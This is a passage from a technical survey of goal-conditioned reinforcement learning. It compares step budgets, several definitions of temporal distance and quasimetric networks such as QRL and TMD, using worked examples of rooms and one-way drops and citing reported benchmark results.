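They tested reachability with a simulated car that could turn by at most 5 degrees per step, and mapped the learned probability for budgets of 7, 15 and 25 steps. The reachable region grew with the budget and had the expected shape, narrow at the sides where the car cannot go directly. They judged the maps by eye and gave no error figure. Their claim that none of the rival methods recover this information is too strong for Q-learning, because the car moves without randomness and an exact discounted value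 of at least $\gamma^h$ therefore marks the same region for a budget of $h$ steps.

On a harder course with walls, the method got the car to its goal 86% of the time, compared with 51% for Q-learning with hindsight relabelling and 80% for a method that imitates relabelled trajectories. On a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, it succeeded 40% of the time and Q-learning 22%. On a pick-and-place task, both succeeded nearly 99% of the time. A version that received the discount as its extra input, instead of the step budget, reached the car's goal only 30% of the time. This comparison put discounting at a disadvantage, because the discount was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Half of the training therefore used discounts below 0.5, at which a goal 16 steps away has a value below 0.00002.

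### The cost of a budget

A budget is an extra input, so the network has to learn an answer for every combination of state, action, goal and number of steps. Naderian and colleagues favoured short budgets early in training, and on the pick-and-place task learning took about half as long as with the naive approach of storing a budget with each recorded step. A budget doesn't shorten the chain of dependent estimates. The answer for 500 steps depends on the answer for 499, and so on down to 0, and without a discount the errors do not shrink along the way.

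In random environments, the method also needed a known lower bound on the distance between two squares. Training used this bound to choose goals that might be reachable, and to set the target to 0 when the goal was too far away to reach in the remaining steps. This improved the results significantly, but the bound supplies part of the answer that a reachability estimate is supposed to give.

The approach also requires choosing a largest step budget. The probability of reaching a goal within 50 steps is 0 whether the goal is impossible to reach or 60 steps away. A budget of one less than the number of states is always enough, but it is too large to be useful for a robot whose states are camera images. Successful routes in the car and robot experiments averaged 8 to 16 steps, so these results don't show whether the approach would work on routes of 500 steps, where discounted values fail.

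Step budgets have not replaced discounting. The value-learning methods of 2025 and 2026 described above all learn discounted values. Step budgets are now used mainly to decide whether to accept a target at all, as in the feasibility evaluator of Zhao and colleagues and in some recent planners that use world models.

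## Temporal distance: counting the steps between states

A network can learn the number of steps between two states directly, instead of converting a score into steps. Researchers call this number the *temporal distance*, but they use the name for several different quantities. These have different values when the recorded agent wasted time or when outcomes are partly random, and an infinite distance does not mean the same thing for all of them.

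### Four distances from A to D

Suppose the agent in the building may also wait in a room, which takes one step. The walker that produced the recordings goes from A to B and from C to D without waiting. At each step in B, it waits with probability 3/4 and jumps down to C with probability 1/4, so it takes 4 steps on average to leave. In one recording, it waited six times before it jumped.

| Quantity | A to D | C to F | C to A |
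|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps possible | 3 | 2 | infinite |
| Expected steps of the best policy | 3 | 2 | infinite |
| Expected steps of the walker | 6 | infinite | infinite |
| Gap in that one recording | 9 | none | none |

The walker never uses the corridor, so its distance to F is infinite even though F is two steps away through the corridor. An infinite distance of this kind comes from how the walker moves, so it doesn't show that F is unreachable.

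The name of the first row comes from *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025). The *minimum action distance* is the smallest number of steps after which some policy has a probability above zero of being at the goal. It is infinite if and only if the goal is impossible to reach.

For a given policy $\pi$, Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, define the distance as the expected number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal. It is 0 at the goal, and everywhere else

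$$d^\pi(s,g) = 1 + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[d^\pi(s',g)\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. For the walker in B with D as the goal, this gives $d = 1 + \tfrac34 d + \tfrac14 \cdot 1$, so $d = 5$. The step from A to B makes 6.

### Averaging the gaps

The simplest way to learn a temporal distance is to take two states from one recording and train a network to predict the number of steps between them. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) describes such a method by Hartikainen and colleagues, in which the *dynamical distance* is the expected number of steps from one state to another, given that the agent visited both in the same episode.

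If the training pairs include every later visit, the average gap is too high even for adjacent states. The recording C, D, C, D contains three pairs that lead from C to D, with gaps of 1, 3 and 1. Their average is 1.67, although D is one step from C.

The condition that the agent visited both states matters more here, because it excludes every failed attempt from the average. No recording leads from C to A, so the network never trains on that pair, and its output for that pair is unreliable. To improve accuracy, the 2021 paper divides the range of distances into bins and trains the network to pick one. Without a bin for "never", the network outputs a finite distance for every goal, including unreachable ones.

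An earlier paper, *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019), defines distance as half the expected round-trip time. The one-way drop makes this distance infinite between A and C in both directions, although C is two steps from A. The paper also notes that the distances drift while the agent's policy is changing, which makes it hard to set a threshold for "close enough to the goal". One remedy it proposes is to have the agent move at random for a fixed number of steps at the end of each episode and learn the distances only from those steps.

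### Treating gaps as upper bounds

If a recorded walk takes 9 steps to get from A to D, D is at most 9 steps from A. It may be closer, because the walker may not have taken the shortest route. Steccanella and colleagues therefore use recorded step counts as upper bounds on the distance.

Upper bounds on short distances combine into bounds on longer ones. In the 9-step recording, moving from A to B, jumping from B to C and moving from C to D each take one step. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two states is never longer than a route through a third, so D is at most 3 steps from A. Steccanella and colleagues use a network that obeys this rule by construction, as the next section explains, so it can also combine moves from different recordings.

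Upper bounds alone aren't enough, because a network that outputs 0 for every pair satisfies all of them. Training must also push states apart. Steccanella and colleagues prove that the minimum action distance is the largest function that obeys the triangle inequality, gives 0 from a state to itself, and gives at most 1 for every possible one-step move. If someone can list all the states and moves, a standard shortest-path algorithm computes it exactly. For recordings, they propose a method called MadDist, which minimizes the sum of three terms:

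$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{d(s_i,s_j)}{j-i}-1\right)^2\right] + w_r\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{d(s,s')}{d_{\max}}\right)^2\right] + w_c\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\,d(s_i,s_j)-(j-i)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are states from one recording, $j-i$ steps apart, $s$ and $s'$ are random states from the whole dataset, and the weights $w_r$ and $w_c$ are hyperparameters.

- The first term pulls the estimate towards the observed gap. It measures relative error, so an error of 2 steps on a gap of 4 counts as much as an error of 50 on a gap of 100.
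- The second term pushes random pairs apart until their distance reaches the setting $d_{\max}$.
- The third term penalizes estimates above an observed gap, for gaps up to a chosen length.

Suppose half the recordings take 3 steps from A to D and half take 9. Minimizing ordinary squared error would give the average, 6. Minimizing the first term alone gives 3.6, because the same error counts more on a short gap than on a long one. Adding the third term with equal weight lowers the estimate to about 3.07, close to the true distance of 3.

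For C and A, nothing in the data keeps the distance small, so the second term increases it until it reaches $d_{\max}$. An impossible goal therefore gets the same distance as any goal that is really $d_{\max}$ or more steps away.

A variant called TDMadDist trains the distance from a state to a random goal to equal 1 plus the estimated distance from the next state to that goal. With A as the goal, the moves between C and D would require $d(C) = 1 + d(D)$ and $d(D) = 1 + d(C)$, which no finite numbers satisfy. The estimates should therefore keep increasing as long as training continues, whereas a false discounted value for A shrinks towards 0.

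Steccanella and colleagues tested both methods in grids and mazes where they knew the true distances. In one grid, the agent can pick up a key but never drop it, so it cannot return to a state without the key. By their measures, MadDist was more accurate than four existing methods in every environment. They measured how well the estimated distances correlated with the true ones and how consistent the ratio between estimated and true distances was. A network that always outputs 1.5 times the true distance would therefore score perfectly on both. Neither measure can include a pair of states with no route from the first to the second unless the infinite distance is replaced with a finite number.

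They then gave the learned distances to a simple planner with access to the exact simulator. In six maze tests, a ball reached its goal in 93% to 100% of attempts with MadDist and 81% to 97% with the method of Wang and colleagues. For a four-legged robot whose recordings showed only random movement, the rates were 80% with MadDist and 49% with Wang and colleagues' method. TDMadDist did worse than MadDist in six of the seven tests.

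### Telling later states from random ones

*Contrastive learning* trains a network to tell whether two states come from the same recording, in the right order, or were matched at random. It doesn't use the gap between them as a target. *C-Planning* (2021) builds on a method of this type, in which the classifier serves as the agent's value function. That method is called C-Learning, but it is different from the step-budget method of the same name in the previous section.

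Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, train on pairs that are a fixed number of steps $\tau$ apart. The ideal score is

$$G(x,y,\tau) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x, \tau)}{p_0(y)}$$

where $p(y \mid x,\tau)$ is the probability that the recorded agent is at $y$ exactly $\tau$ steps after $x$, and $p_0(y)$ is how often $y$ occurs among the random partners. A score of 0 means that $y$ is no more common after $x$ than anywhere else. If $y$ never follows $x$, the score is minus infinity.

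Unlike averaging gaps, this training covers the pair of C and A. That pair appears among the random matches but never among the real ones, so training keeps lowering its score. Training also keeps lowering the score of two states that are connected by a route but never appear together in one recording.

The score depends on how the recorded agent behaved. For an agent that moves at random, Kong and colleagues prove that scores over short times reveal the length of the shortest path around walls. Over longer times, scores mainly show which room a state is in, because the agent's starting position within a room stops affecting where it is long before it finds the door. Over very long times, the starting point has no effect on the score. These results assume that every move is as likely as its reverse, which excludes one-way drops.

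Wang and colleagues found the same dependence using recordings of a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, driven by random actions. The contrastive scores mostly resembled the random driver's distances rather than a good driver's. On a scale where a controller with full knowledge of the environment scores 100, an agent that used these scores to reach nine goals averaged 54, with large differences between runs. Making the network obey the triangle inequality raised the average to 72, and their own method, which aims to learn the best policy's distances, scored 86.

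### Nearly certain, but infinitely far

Suppose a plank leads from room D to a balcony. The agent gets across in one step 99 times in 100, and otherwise falls into a pit with no exit. The expected time to reach the balcony is infinite because the agent may never arrive. It would also be infinite if the agent got across only once in 100 tries, as it is for the sealed room E. An agent that rejected every goal at an infinite expected distance would reject a balcony it almost always reaches, and nearly any real task in which an irreversible accident is possible, however unlikely.

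The other definitions have the opposite problem, because they ignore the chance of failure. The minimum action distance to the balcony is 1 whether the plank holds 99% of the time or 1%, because it depends only on which moves are possible. Steccanella and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the distance stays the same when the probabilities change but the possible moves do not. The average gap in recordings that reached the balcony is also 1 in both cases, because it leaves out the failed attempts.

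Stopping training early can give more useful estimates than the exact expected time. Starting all estimates at 0 and applying the recursion for the expected time 1,000 times gives the average time when every attempt is cut off at 1,000 steps. This average is about 11 for the safe plank, 990 for the dangerous one and 1,000 for room E.

### The successor distance

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, propose a distance that separates the three cases without a cut-off. Imagine that before each step, the agent's walk ends with probability $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Let $p^\pi(g \mid s)$ be the probability that an agent that starts in $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ is at $g$ when the walk ends. The *successor distance* is

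$$d_{SD}(s,g) = \min_\pi \log\frac{p^\pi(g \mid g)}{p^\pi(g \mid s)}$$

The numerator corrects for how long the agent stays at the goal. At a discount of 0.99, $p^\pi(g \mid g)$ is 1 if the agent stays there forever, but only 0.01 if it passes through once and never returns. Without the correction, a goal where the agent can stay would seem much closer than one it can only pass through.

Myers and colleagues show that $p^\pi(g \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^{\tau_g}]\; p^\pi(g \mid g)$, where $\tau_g$ is the hitting time. The correction therefore cancels, which leaves

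$$d_{SD}(s,g) = -\log \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\gamma^{\tau_g}\right]$$

The expectation is the arrival value from the previous section, so the successor distance is minus the logarithm of the best achievable value. On a route without randomness, each step adds $\log(1/\gamma)$, about 0.01005 at a discount of 0.99. Dividing the distance by $\log(1/\gamma)$ converts it into steps, as the conversion formula for values does.

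For the safe plank, the best value is $0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.9801$. Its negative logarithm is 0.0201, which is exactly two steps.

| Distance from D | Plank that holds 99% of the time | Plank that holds 1% of the time | Sealed room E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps possible | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Expected steps of the best policy | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Average gap in successful recordings | 1 | 1 | no data |
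| Successor distance, in steps at discount 0.99 | 2 | 459 | infinite |

The 1% risk adds exactly one step only because the chance of success equals the discount. At a discount of 0.999 the equivalent safe plank is 11 steps long, and at 0.9 it is 1.1 steps long. The successor distance is also ambiguous in the same way as discounted values, so 459 steps could mean a dangerous plank or a long, perfectly safe corridor.

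Myers and colleagues list as a limitation that their distance can be infinite in environments where the agent can't get from every state to every other. This is an advantage for recognizing impossible goals, because the exact distance is infinite only when no policy has any chance of reaching the goal.

This distance can be learned with contrastive training. A perfectly trained contrastive score equals $\log p^\pi(g \mid s,a)$ minus a term that depends only on the goal, where $a$ is the first action. Subtracting the score for reaching $g$ from $s$ from the score for reaching $g$ from $g$ itself removes that term and leaves the distance. One version of the method represents the score as a goal term minus a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, then discards the goal term after training. The other trains an ordinary score first and then fits such a distance to the score differences.

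Learning a logarithm helps distinguish distant goals from impossible ones. At a discount of 0.99, the values of a goal 1,000 steps away and an impossible goal differ by only 0.00004, but their logarithms are about −10 and minus infinity. However, the sampling picks training pairs 1,000 or more steps apart only about once in 23,000 draws.

Temporal distance is defined by how many steps the best policy would take, but the training pairs come from recorded behaviour, which may be worse. Steccanella and colleagues therefore object that the learned distances reflect a particular behaviour and are hard to interpret. The triangle inequality partly corrects for this by letting the network combine good segments of different recordings.

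The experiments support that last point. Myers and colleagues recorded four types of one-directional path on a plane and asked agents to travel between points that never appeared on the same path. Their agent reached about 80% of random goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. They also tested small networks in the largest maze of a standard test with a four-legged robot. The one-step version succeeded 68% of the time with one set of recordings and 75% with another, compared with 49% and 54% for plain contrastive learning and 53% and 52% for Wang and colleagues' method. Myers and colleagues attribute part of the gain to a distance that is well defined under randomness, but neither experiment varied how random the environment was.

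### Which distances obey the triangle inequality

Myers and colleagues write that earlier definitions of temporal distance in random environments broke the triangle inequality, while Wang and colleagues write that optimal values obey it in every environment. Both claims can be true because they concern different quantities.

Wang and colleagues' claim is about the expected total cost of the best policy, without a discount. An agent going from $s$ to $g$ can travel through $w$, so the best plan can't take longer on average than that route, even when outcomes are random. If either leg has an infinite expected time, the triangle inequality holds trivially. The minimum action distance obeys the inequality for the same reason.

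The successor distance relies on the same two-leg plan. What happens after the agent reaches $w$ doesn't depend on how long it took to get there, so the value of the plan is the product of the values of its legs. The best value from $s$ to $g$ is at least that product, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$d_{SD}(s,g) \le d_{SD}(s,w) + d_{SD}(w,g)$$

Other distances can violate the triangle inequality. One is the average number of steps between two states, taken over the recordings that contain both. Suppose a lift takes the agent from $s$ to $w$ in one step on 1 trip in 100, and $w$ is one step from $g$. On the other trips, the agent takes a 50-step detour to $g$ that bypasses $w$. The average is then 1 from $s$ to $w$ and 1 from $w$ to $g$, but about 49.5 from $s$ to $g$. The average from $s$ to $w$ is misleadingly short because it leaves out the 99% of trips that never reach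 $w$.

The uncorrected contrastive score can violate the triangle inequality even when nothing is random. Suppose there are three rooms in a row, and the agent always moves forward and stays in the last one. If the training pairs start equally often in each room and the discount is 0.99, the score's distance from the first room to the last is about 41 steps longer than the sum of its distances from the first room to the second and from the second to the last.

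The expected time to reach a goal under a suboptimal policy can also break the rule. In Wang and colleagues' counterexample, applied to the building, the agent goes from A to B when the goal is B, and jumps from B down to C when the goal is C. But if it starts in A and the goal is C, it stays where it is. Going from A to B and from B to C takes one step each, yet the agent never gets from A to C. Durugkar and colleagues present their expected time as a distance that obeys the rule. This is correct for a policy that behaves the same way whatever the goal, but their policies receive the goal as an input.

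Myers and colleagues also call it unclear whether the distance in Wang and colleagues' method satisfies the rule in random environments. The expected cost in the theorem satisfies it, and so does the network's output, by construction, but in a random environment the two are different numbers. The training method assumes that nothing happens by chance, so it treats every recorded move as one the agent can repeat at will. A single recording of a successful crossing would put the balcony one step from D, however often the plank breaks.

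## Quasimetrics: distances that depend on direction

Room D is three steps from A, but no route leads from D back to A. An ordinary distance can't express this, because it is the same in both directions. A *quasimetric* is a distance without that restriction. It assigns a number of at least 0 to every ordered pair of points and obeys two rules:

$$d(x,x) = 0, \qquad d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$$

The lowest cost of reaching a goal satisfies both rules in every environment, including random ones. Researchers have therefore designed networks whose outputs satisfy them whatever the training data.

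### The cost of reaching a goal

Let $d^*(s,g)$ be the expected total cost of the best policy from $s$ to $g$. Costs are never negative, so $d^*$ is never negative, and $d^*(g,g) = 0$ because an agent already at the goal incurs no cost. The triangle inequality holds because, as the previous section explained, the agent can choose to go through a third state, so the best policy's expected cost is no higher than the cost of that route.

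When each step costs 1, the four recorded rooms have these distances:

| From \ to | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | infinite | infinite | 0 | 1 |
| D | infinite | infinite | 1 | 0 |

The infinite entries form a block because of the triangle inequality. C and D are one step apart in both directions, and so are A and B. If an estimate wrongly puts the distance from C to A at 50 steps, the inequality makes all four entries finite, with at most 51 steps from D to A and at most 52 from D to B.

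Wang and colleagues also prove the converse, that every quasimetric is the optimal cost of some environment. Their proof builds an environment in which every state is also an action, and choosing action $x$ in state $s$ takes the agent straight to $x$ at a cost of $d(s,x)$. Going directly to a goal costs $d(s,g)$, and by the triangle inequality no detour costs less. A network restricted to quasimetrics can therefore represent every possible set of optimal costs, and it excludes only functions that could not be optimal costs in any environment. The restriction comes from having many goals, because with only one goal the optimal cost can be any function of the state.

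Their definition allows only finite distances, however, so the theorem doesn't cover the building. In the environment that the proof constructs, the agent can jump from any state to any other at a finite cost. An earlier paper, *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (Wang and Isola, 2022), allows infinite distances, and the proof still works under its definition if the environment offers a jump only where the distance is finite. The distance from D to A is infinite, so no chain of these jumps can lead from D to A, because the triangle inequality would then make that distance finite.

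Wang and colleagues' appendix doesn't cover unreachable goals. Infinity appears only once, in the example of a poor policy whose costs violate the triangle inequality. The proofs about training assume either that a shortest path connects every pair of states or that all optimal costs are below some common limit.

### Networks that obey the triangle inequality

The obvious design, a single network that takes both states as input and is trained to output a distance, does not guarantee the triangle inequality. Wang and Isola report that penalizing violations during training helps only slightly.

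The usual alternative uses an encoder to turn each state into a vector, then computes the distance between two states by applying a fixed formula to their vectors. If the formula is a quasimetric on vectors, the whole network is a quasimetric on states, because the encoder only determines which vector represents each state.

Wang and Isola's *interval quasimetric embedding* computes the distance from a start to a goal using a vector $u$ for the start and a vector $v$ for the goal.

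1. Arrange the numbers in each vector into several rows of equal length.
2. For each position in a row, draw the interval from $u$'s number up to $v$'s number. If $v$'s number is not larger, there is no interval.
3. Measure the total length of the line that the intervals in the row cover, counting overlaps once.
4. Combine the lengths of the rows, either by adding them up or by taking a weighted average of the largest and the mean.

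For example, if a row is (0, 2) for the start and (3, 5) for the goal, the intervals run from 0 to 3 and from 2 to 5. Together they cover 5 units, because the overlap from 2 to 3 counts only once. From the goal back to the start, both numbers decrease, so there are no intervals and the distance is 0.

One row of two numbers per room is enough for the building:

| Room | First number | Second number |
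|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 112 |
| B | 1 | 111 |
| C | 2 | 11 |
| D | 3 | 10 |

From A to D, the first number rises from 0 to 3 and the second falls, so the distance is 3. From D to A, the first number falls and the second rises from 10 to 112, so the distance is 102. All the distances between connected rooms are exactly right, and each of the four impossible trips gets a distance of at least 100. The gap between B and C in the second column could be a million instead of 100, but it can't be infinite, because the formula gives a finite distance for finite numbers.

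The triangle inequality holds because the intervals from $u$ to $v$ and from $v$ to $w$ together cover every point between $u$'s number and $w$'s number. If a point lies below $v$'s number, the first interval covers it, and otherwise the second does. The intervals for the direct trip therefore never cover more than the intervals for the two legs combined.

Wang and Isola prove that the version with the largest row and the mean can represent any quasimetric on a finite set of states exactly, provided all distances are finite. The construction gives each state a list of its distances to every state. The distance from $x$ to $y$ is then the largest amount by which an entry in $x$'s list exceeds the matching entry in $y$'s list. The entry for $y$ gives exactly $d(x,y)$, and by the triangle inequality no other entry gives more. With infinite distances, the construction fails even for adjacent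 rooms such as C and D. Their lists both contain infinity in the entry for A, and infinity minus infinity is undefined.

Several later methods instead use *metric residual networks*, whose distance is the sum of a one-way part and a symmetric part. The one-way part is the largest amount by which any number in one vector exceeds its counterpart in the other. The symmetric part was originally the squared straight-line distance, which violates the triangle inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from the first to the last is 4, but the two legs add up to 2. Wang and Isola corrected this by leaving out the square.

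They compared the designs on a graph of 685,230 web pages, where the distance from one page to another is the number of links a reader has to follow. Some pages can't be reached from others. They trained every network on the true distances for 2.5 million pairs of pages.

| Network | Average error on reachable pairs | Average output on unreachable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Interval embedding, rows added | 1.3 | 118 |
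| Interval embedding, largest and mean | 1.3 | 90 |
| Metric residual network, corrected | 2.5 | 130 |
| Best unconstrained network | 2.1 | 60 |
| Best symmetric distance | 7.5 | 54 |

The outputs for unreachable pairs are finite because training compared discounted distances, with a discount factor of 0.9. An unreachable pair has a target of 0, and an output of 60 links is already discounted to 0.002, so little error remains to correct. The averages also don't show how many unreachable pairs got a distance that would be plausible for a reachable one. These networks also had an advantage over an agent that learns from recordings, because their training data labeled which pairs were unreachable.

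### Pushing states apart

Imagine two objects connected by several chains. If someone pulls the objects apart, the shortest chain stops them, and the distance between them is then its length. *Quasimetric reinforcement learning* (QRL), the method by Wang and colleagues, applies this idea to states. Each recorded step is a link of fixed length, and training pulls all the states apart:

$$\max_d \; \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\left[d(s,g)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(s,s') \le c(s,s') \text{ for every recorded step}$$

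Here $d$ is a quasimetric network, $c(s,s')$ is the cost of the step from $s$ to $s'$, and $s$ and $g$ are random states from the data.

By the triangle inequality, the limits add up along any recorded route, so $d(s,g)$ can't exceed the cost of the lowest-cost route. The true cost $d^*$ is itself a quasimetric that satisfies every limit. If the data contain every possible step and outcomes aren't random, $d^*$ also reaches this upper bound for all pairs at once, so it is the solution. Steccanella and colleagues' characterization of the minimum action distance, from the previous section, is the same result for steps that all cost 1.

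In the building, the recorded steps are A to B, B to A, B to C, C to D and D to C, each of length 1. The distance from A to D can be at most 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and maximizing makes it exactly 3. No chain of steps leads from D to A, because the recorded steps out of C and D lead only to C and D, so the distance from D to A can grow without limit.

This is a problem for the theory. If distances have to be finite, there is no best solution, because a larger distance from D to A is always better. If they can be infinite, there are too many solutions. For example, a function that gives infinity for the four impossible trips and 0 for all other pairs is a quasimetric and respects every limit. Its average is infinite, as is the average of the true distances, but it puts D at 0 steps from A.

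The practical version of the method avoids both problems, although Wang and colleagues changed the objective for a different reason. Maximizing the plain average made the network's weights grow and slowed training down. They therefore maximize the average of a transformed distance:

$$\phi(d) = -100\,\log\left(1 + e^{\,5 - d/100}\right)$$

The paper calls this function convex, but it is concave, because it rises steeply at first and then flattens out just below 0. One more step of distance adds 0.99 to the score at distance 0, 0.5 at distance 500 and 0.007 at distance 1,000. Because the score can't exceed 0, an unreachable pair can't outweigh the others, and the best solution is again the true distance for every pair. For unreachable pairs that distance is infinite, so training approaches it but never reaches it.

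The final distance from D to A depends on how long training lasts and on the constants in $\phi$. If gradient ascent adjusted this distance directly, then once the curve had flattened, training ten times as long would add only about 230 steps. For simulated robot tasks with 50-step episodes, the paper uses a version of $\phi$ whose slope falls to one half at a distance of 15 instead of 500, so the same impossible goal would end up at a much smaller distance.

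For the agent in C, the objective gives the following results:

| Goal | True distance | Learned distance |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 |
| A | infinite | grows until $\phi$ flattens |
| F | 2 | grows in the same way, if training includes F as a goal |
| E, P | infinite | grows in the same way, if training includes them as goals |

The condition in the last two rows matters because QRL normally draws its training goals from the recorded data, so its distances to E, F and P are guesses, as with goal-conditioned values. Adding their pictures to the training goals would increase QRL's distances to all three, including F, because no recorded step leads to any of them.

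Even so, a large learned distance is informative. If no recorded step exceeds its limit, a learned distance of 600 proves that no route of fewer than 600 recorded steps exists. This doesn't show that F is unreachable, because the proof covers only routes made of recorded steps. A small learned distance is weaker evidence, because training may not have pushed the two states apart yet. The previous sections found the opposite for discounted values, where the values that can be trusted are those that suggest the goal is close.

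### Guarantees when the limits are loose

In practice, training can't enforce every limit exactly, so Wang and colleagues require only that the average squared excess over all recorded steps stay below $\varepsilon^2$, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ in all their experiments. A weight on the excess increases when this average is above $\varepsilon^2$ and decreases when it is below. If every step exceeds its limit by 0.25, each step in the building has a length of 1.25, and the distance from A to D is 3.75.

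The average error can also be small when the error on a rare step is large. Suppose the drop from B to C makes up 1% of the recorded steps and all other steps stay within their limits. The drop can then have a length of 3.5, which makes the distance from A to D 5.5. Lengthening this step increases the objective more than lengthening most others, because every route from A or B to C or D uses it.

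Their Theorem 3 assumes that the learned distance for every step, not just the average step, exceeds the step's cost by at most $\varepsilon$. The learned distance is then between $(1+\varepsilon)\,d^* - \sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $(1+\varepsilon)\,d^*$ for all but a fraction of pairs, and that fraction is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times the average true distance. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this bound is above 1, and so useless, when the average distance is more than two steps. If any pairs are unreachable, the average is infinite and the bound is useless for every $\varepsilon$. For environments where every state is reachable, the theorem does give some reassurance, because it shows that the errors would disappear if $\varepsilon$ could be made small enough.

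To choose an action, the agent also needs to know how far the goal will be after each possible move. QRL trains a small world model to predict the next latent state, then measures the distance from that state to the goal. If the predicted and actual next states are within $\delta$ of each other in both directions, the triangle inequality guarantees that using the prediction changes the estimated distance to any goal by at most $\delta$. A model that is accurate for single steps therefore gives accurate comparisons between actions even for distant goals, as long as the learned distances are right.

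### The MountainCar study

Wang and colleagues first tested QRL in MountainCar, the hill-climbing task from the previous section. They rounded the car's position and speed to a 160 by 160 grid, which left only 25,600 states, few enough to calculate the true distances. The data consisted of about 200,000 steps of random driving. From every possible starting state, each agent had 200 steps to reach either the top of the hill or one of nine other states. In the table below, 100 is the score of a planner that knows every possible transition.

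| Method | Top of the hill | Nine other goals |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 95.9 | 85.6 |
| QRL's objective with a symmetric distance | 96.1 | 73.3 |
| Q-learning with hindsight relabelling | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric network | 96.3 | 85.5 |
| Exact planner that knows only the recorded transitions | 69.2 | 75.9 |

Ordinary Q-learning scored highest, at 98.7, when it trained only to reach the top of the hill, but it failed when it had to learn many goals at once. The symmetric distance was good enough for the hilltop but lost about 12 points on the other goals. A car rolls downhill more easily than it climbs, so a distance that is the same both ways can't fit all the goals.

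QRL also beat the exact planner that used only the recorded transitions. Its network must have generalised usefully to unrecorded transitions, probably because the car behaves similarly in neighbouring states. This is encouraging for unfamiliar goals, but the gaps in these data lie between recorded states, and a corridor that no recording entered is a harder case.

The study gives limited evidence about the distances themselves. It compared maps of the learned and true distances by eye and concluded that only QRL recovered the true structure, but it reported no measure of the error. Every goal was also reachable from at least some starting states, and the scores don't separate out the starting states from which a goal was unreachable.

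Q-learning with a quasimetric network did as well as QRL here, but it was among the worst methods in later tests with a simulated robot arm. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the arm's continuous range of actions. Q-learning can't compare all of them, so it trains a separate policy network and estimates that policy's costs. An imperfect policy's costs can violate the triangle inequality, and a quasimetric network can't represent costs that do. QRL avoids this problem because it estimates only the optimal costs. On the arm's pushing task, QRL needed about a fifth as much experience as contrastive learning to reach the same success rate.

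### Environments with random outcomes

QRL assumes that nothing happens by chance, so it misjudges the plank in the previous section. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) propose Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD) to correct this in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*. TMD first uses contrastive learning to estimate the successor distance of the recorded behaviour, then improves this estimate in three ways.

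The first is the triangle inequality, which the network obeys by construction and which combines parts of different recordings.

The second is a rule about actions. TMD treats "in state $s$, having chosen action $a$" as a point of its own, and training pushes the distance from $s$ to this point towards 0, because choosing is free. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,(s,a)) + d((s,a),g) = d((s,a),g)$$

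for every action $a$. The distance from a state is therefore never longer than the distance after the best action, and the method doesn't have to search for that action.

The third is a rule about chance. The distance after an action has to match the average over the possible next states $s'$:

$$e^{-d((s,a),g)} = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[e^{-d(s',g)}\right]$$

For the safe and the dangerous plank, this rule gives 2 and 459 steps, the successor distances from the previous section.

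Myers and colleagues prove that repeating these three corrections leads to the optimal successor distance, even in random environments, provided the recorded behaviour covers every state and every action. TMD starts with distances that are too long and shortens them, whereas QRL pushes distances up from below. In TMD's exact form, the distance from C to A would start out infinite, and none of the corrections could shorten it, because every route they could use also has an infinite distance. But the paper defines distances as finite numbers, so the theorem doesn't formally cover this case. The coverage condition also excludes F, because F would no longer be unfamiliar if the recordings included the step into the corridor.

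The actual algorithm adds the corrections to the contrastive training loss with a weight, rather than repeating them one after another. In theory, this weight should increase during training until only the corrections count, but a constant weight was good enough in practice.

They tested TMD on OGBench, a benchmark in which agents learn from previously recorded data to reach goals in mazes and to manipulate objects. Some of the mazes contain teleporters with random outcomes. In one of these, a simulated four-legged robot reached its goals 50% of the time with TMD, compared with 20% for contrastive learning and 2% for QRL. In another, where the agent is just a moving point, TMD reached 29%, contrastive learning 4% and QRL 9%. But two methods that don't enforce the triangle inequality coped better with the random outcomes in that maze. One, which learns ordinary values without a quasimetric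 network, reached 44%, and the other, which simply imitates the recordings, reached 32%.

### Routes of thousands of steps

The rule about chance connects each state only to the next one, so long routes again need long chains of updates. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, make longer jumps. Their method, multistep quasimetric estimation (MQE), compares the distance from the present state with the distance from a later state in the same recording, $k$ steps ahead:

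$$e^{-d((s,a),g)} \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{k}\, e^{-d(s_{t+k},\,g)}\right]$$

In the OGBench tests without camera images, $k$ is 1 a fifth of the time. Otherwise it is random and averages about 20 when the goal is far enough away.

The drawback is that a jump of 20 steps includes any time the recorded agent wasted. If the walker in room B waited ten steps before it jumped, a 20-step jump that spans the wait counts those ten steps as distance. MQE also uses the triangle inequality and the rule about actions, but they can correct this only partly. Its guarantee is therefore weaker than TMD's. MQE is guaranteed only to produce a policy at least as good as the one that made the recordings, and the proof assumes that there are finitely many states and that the recordings contain every action in every state.

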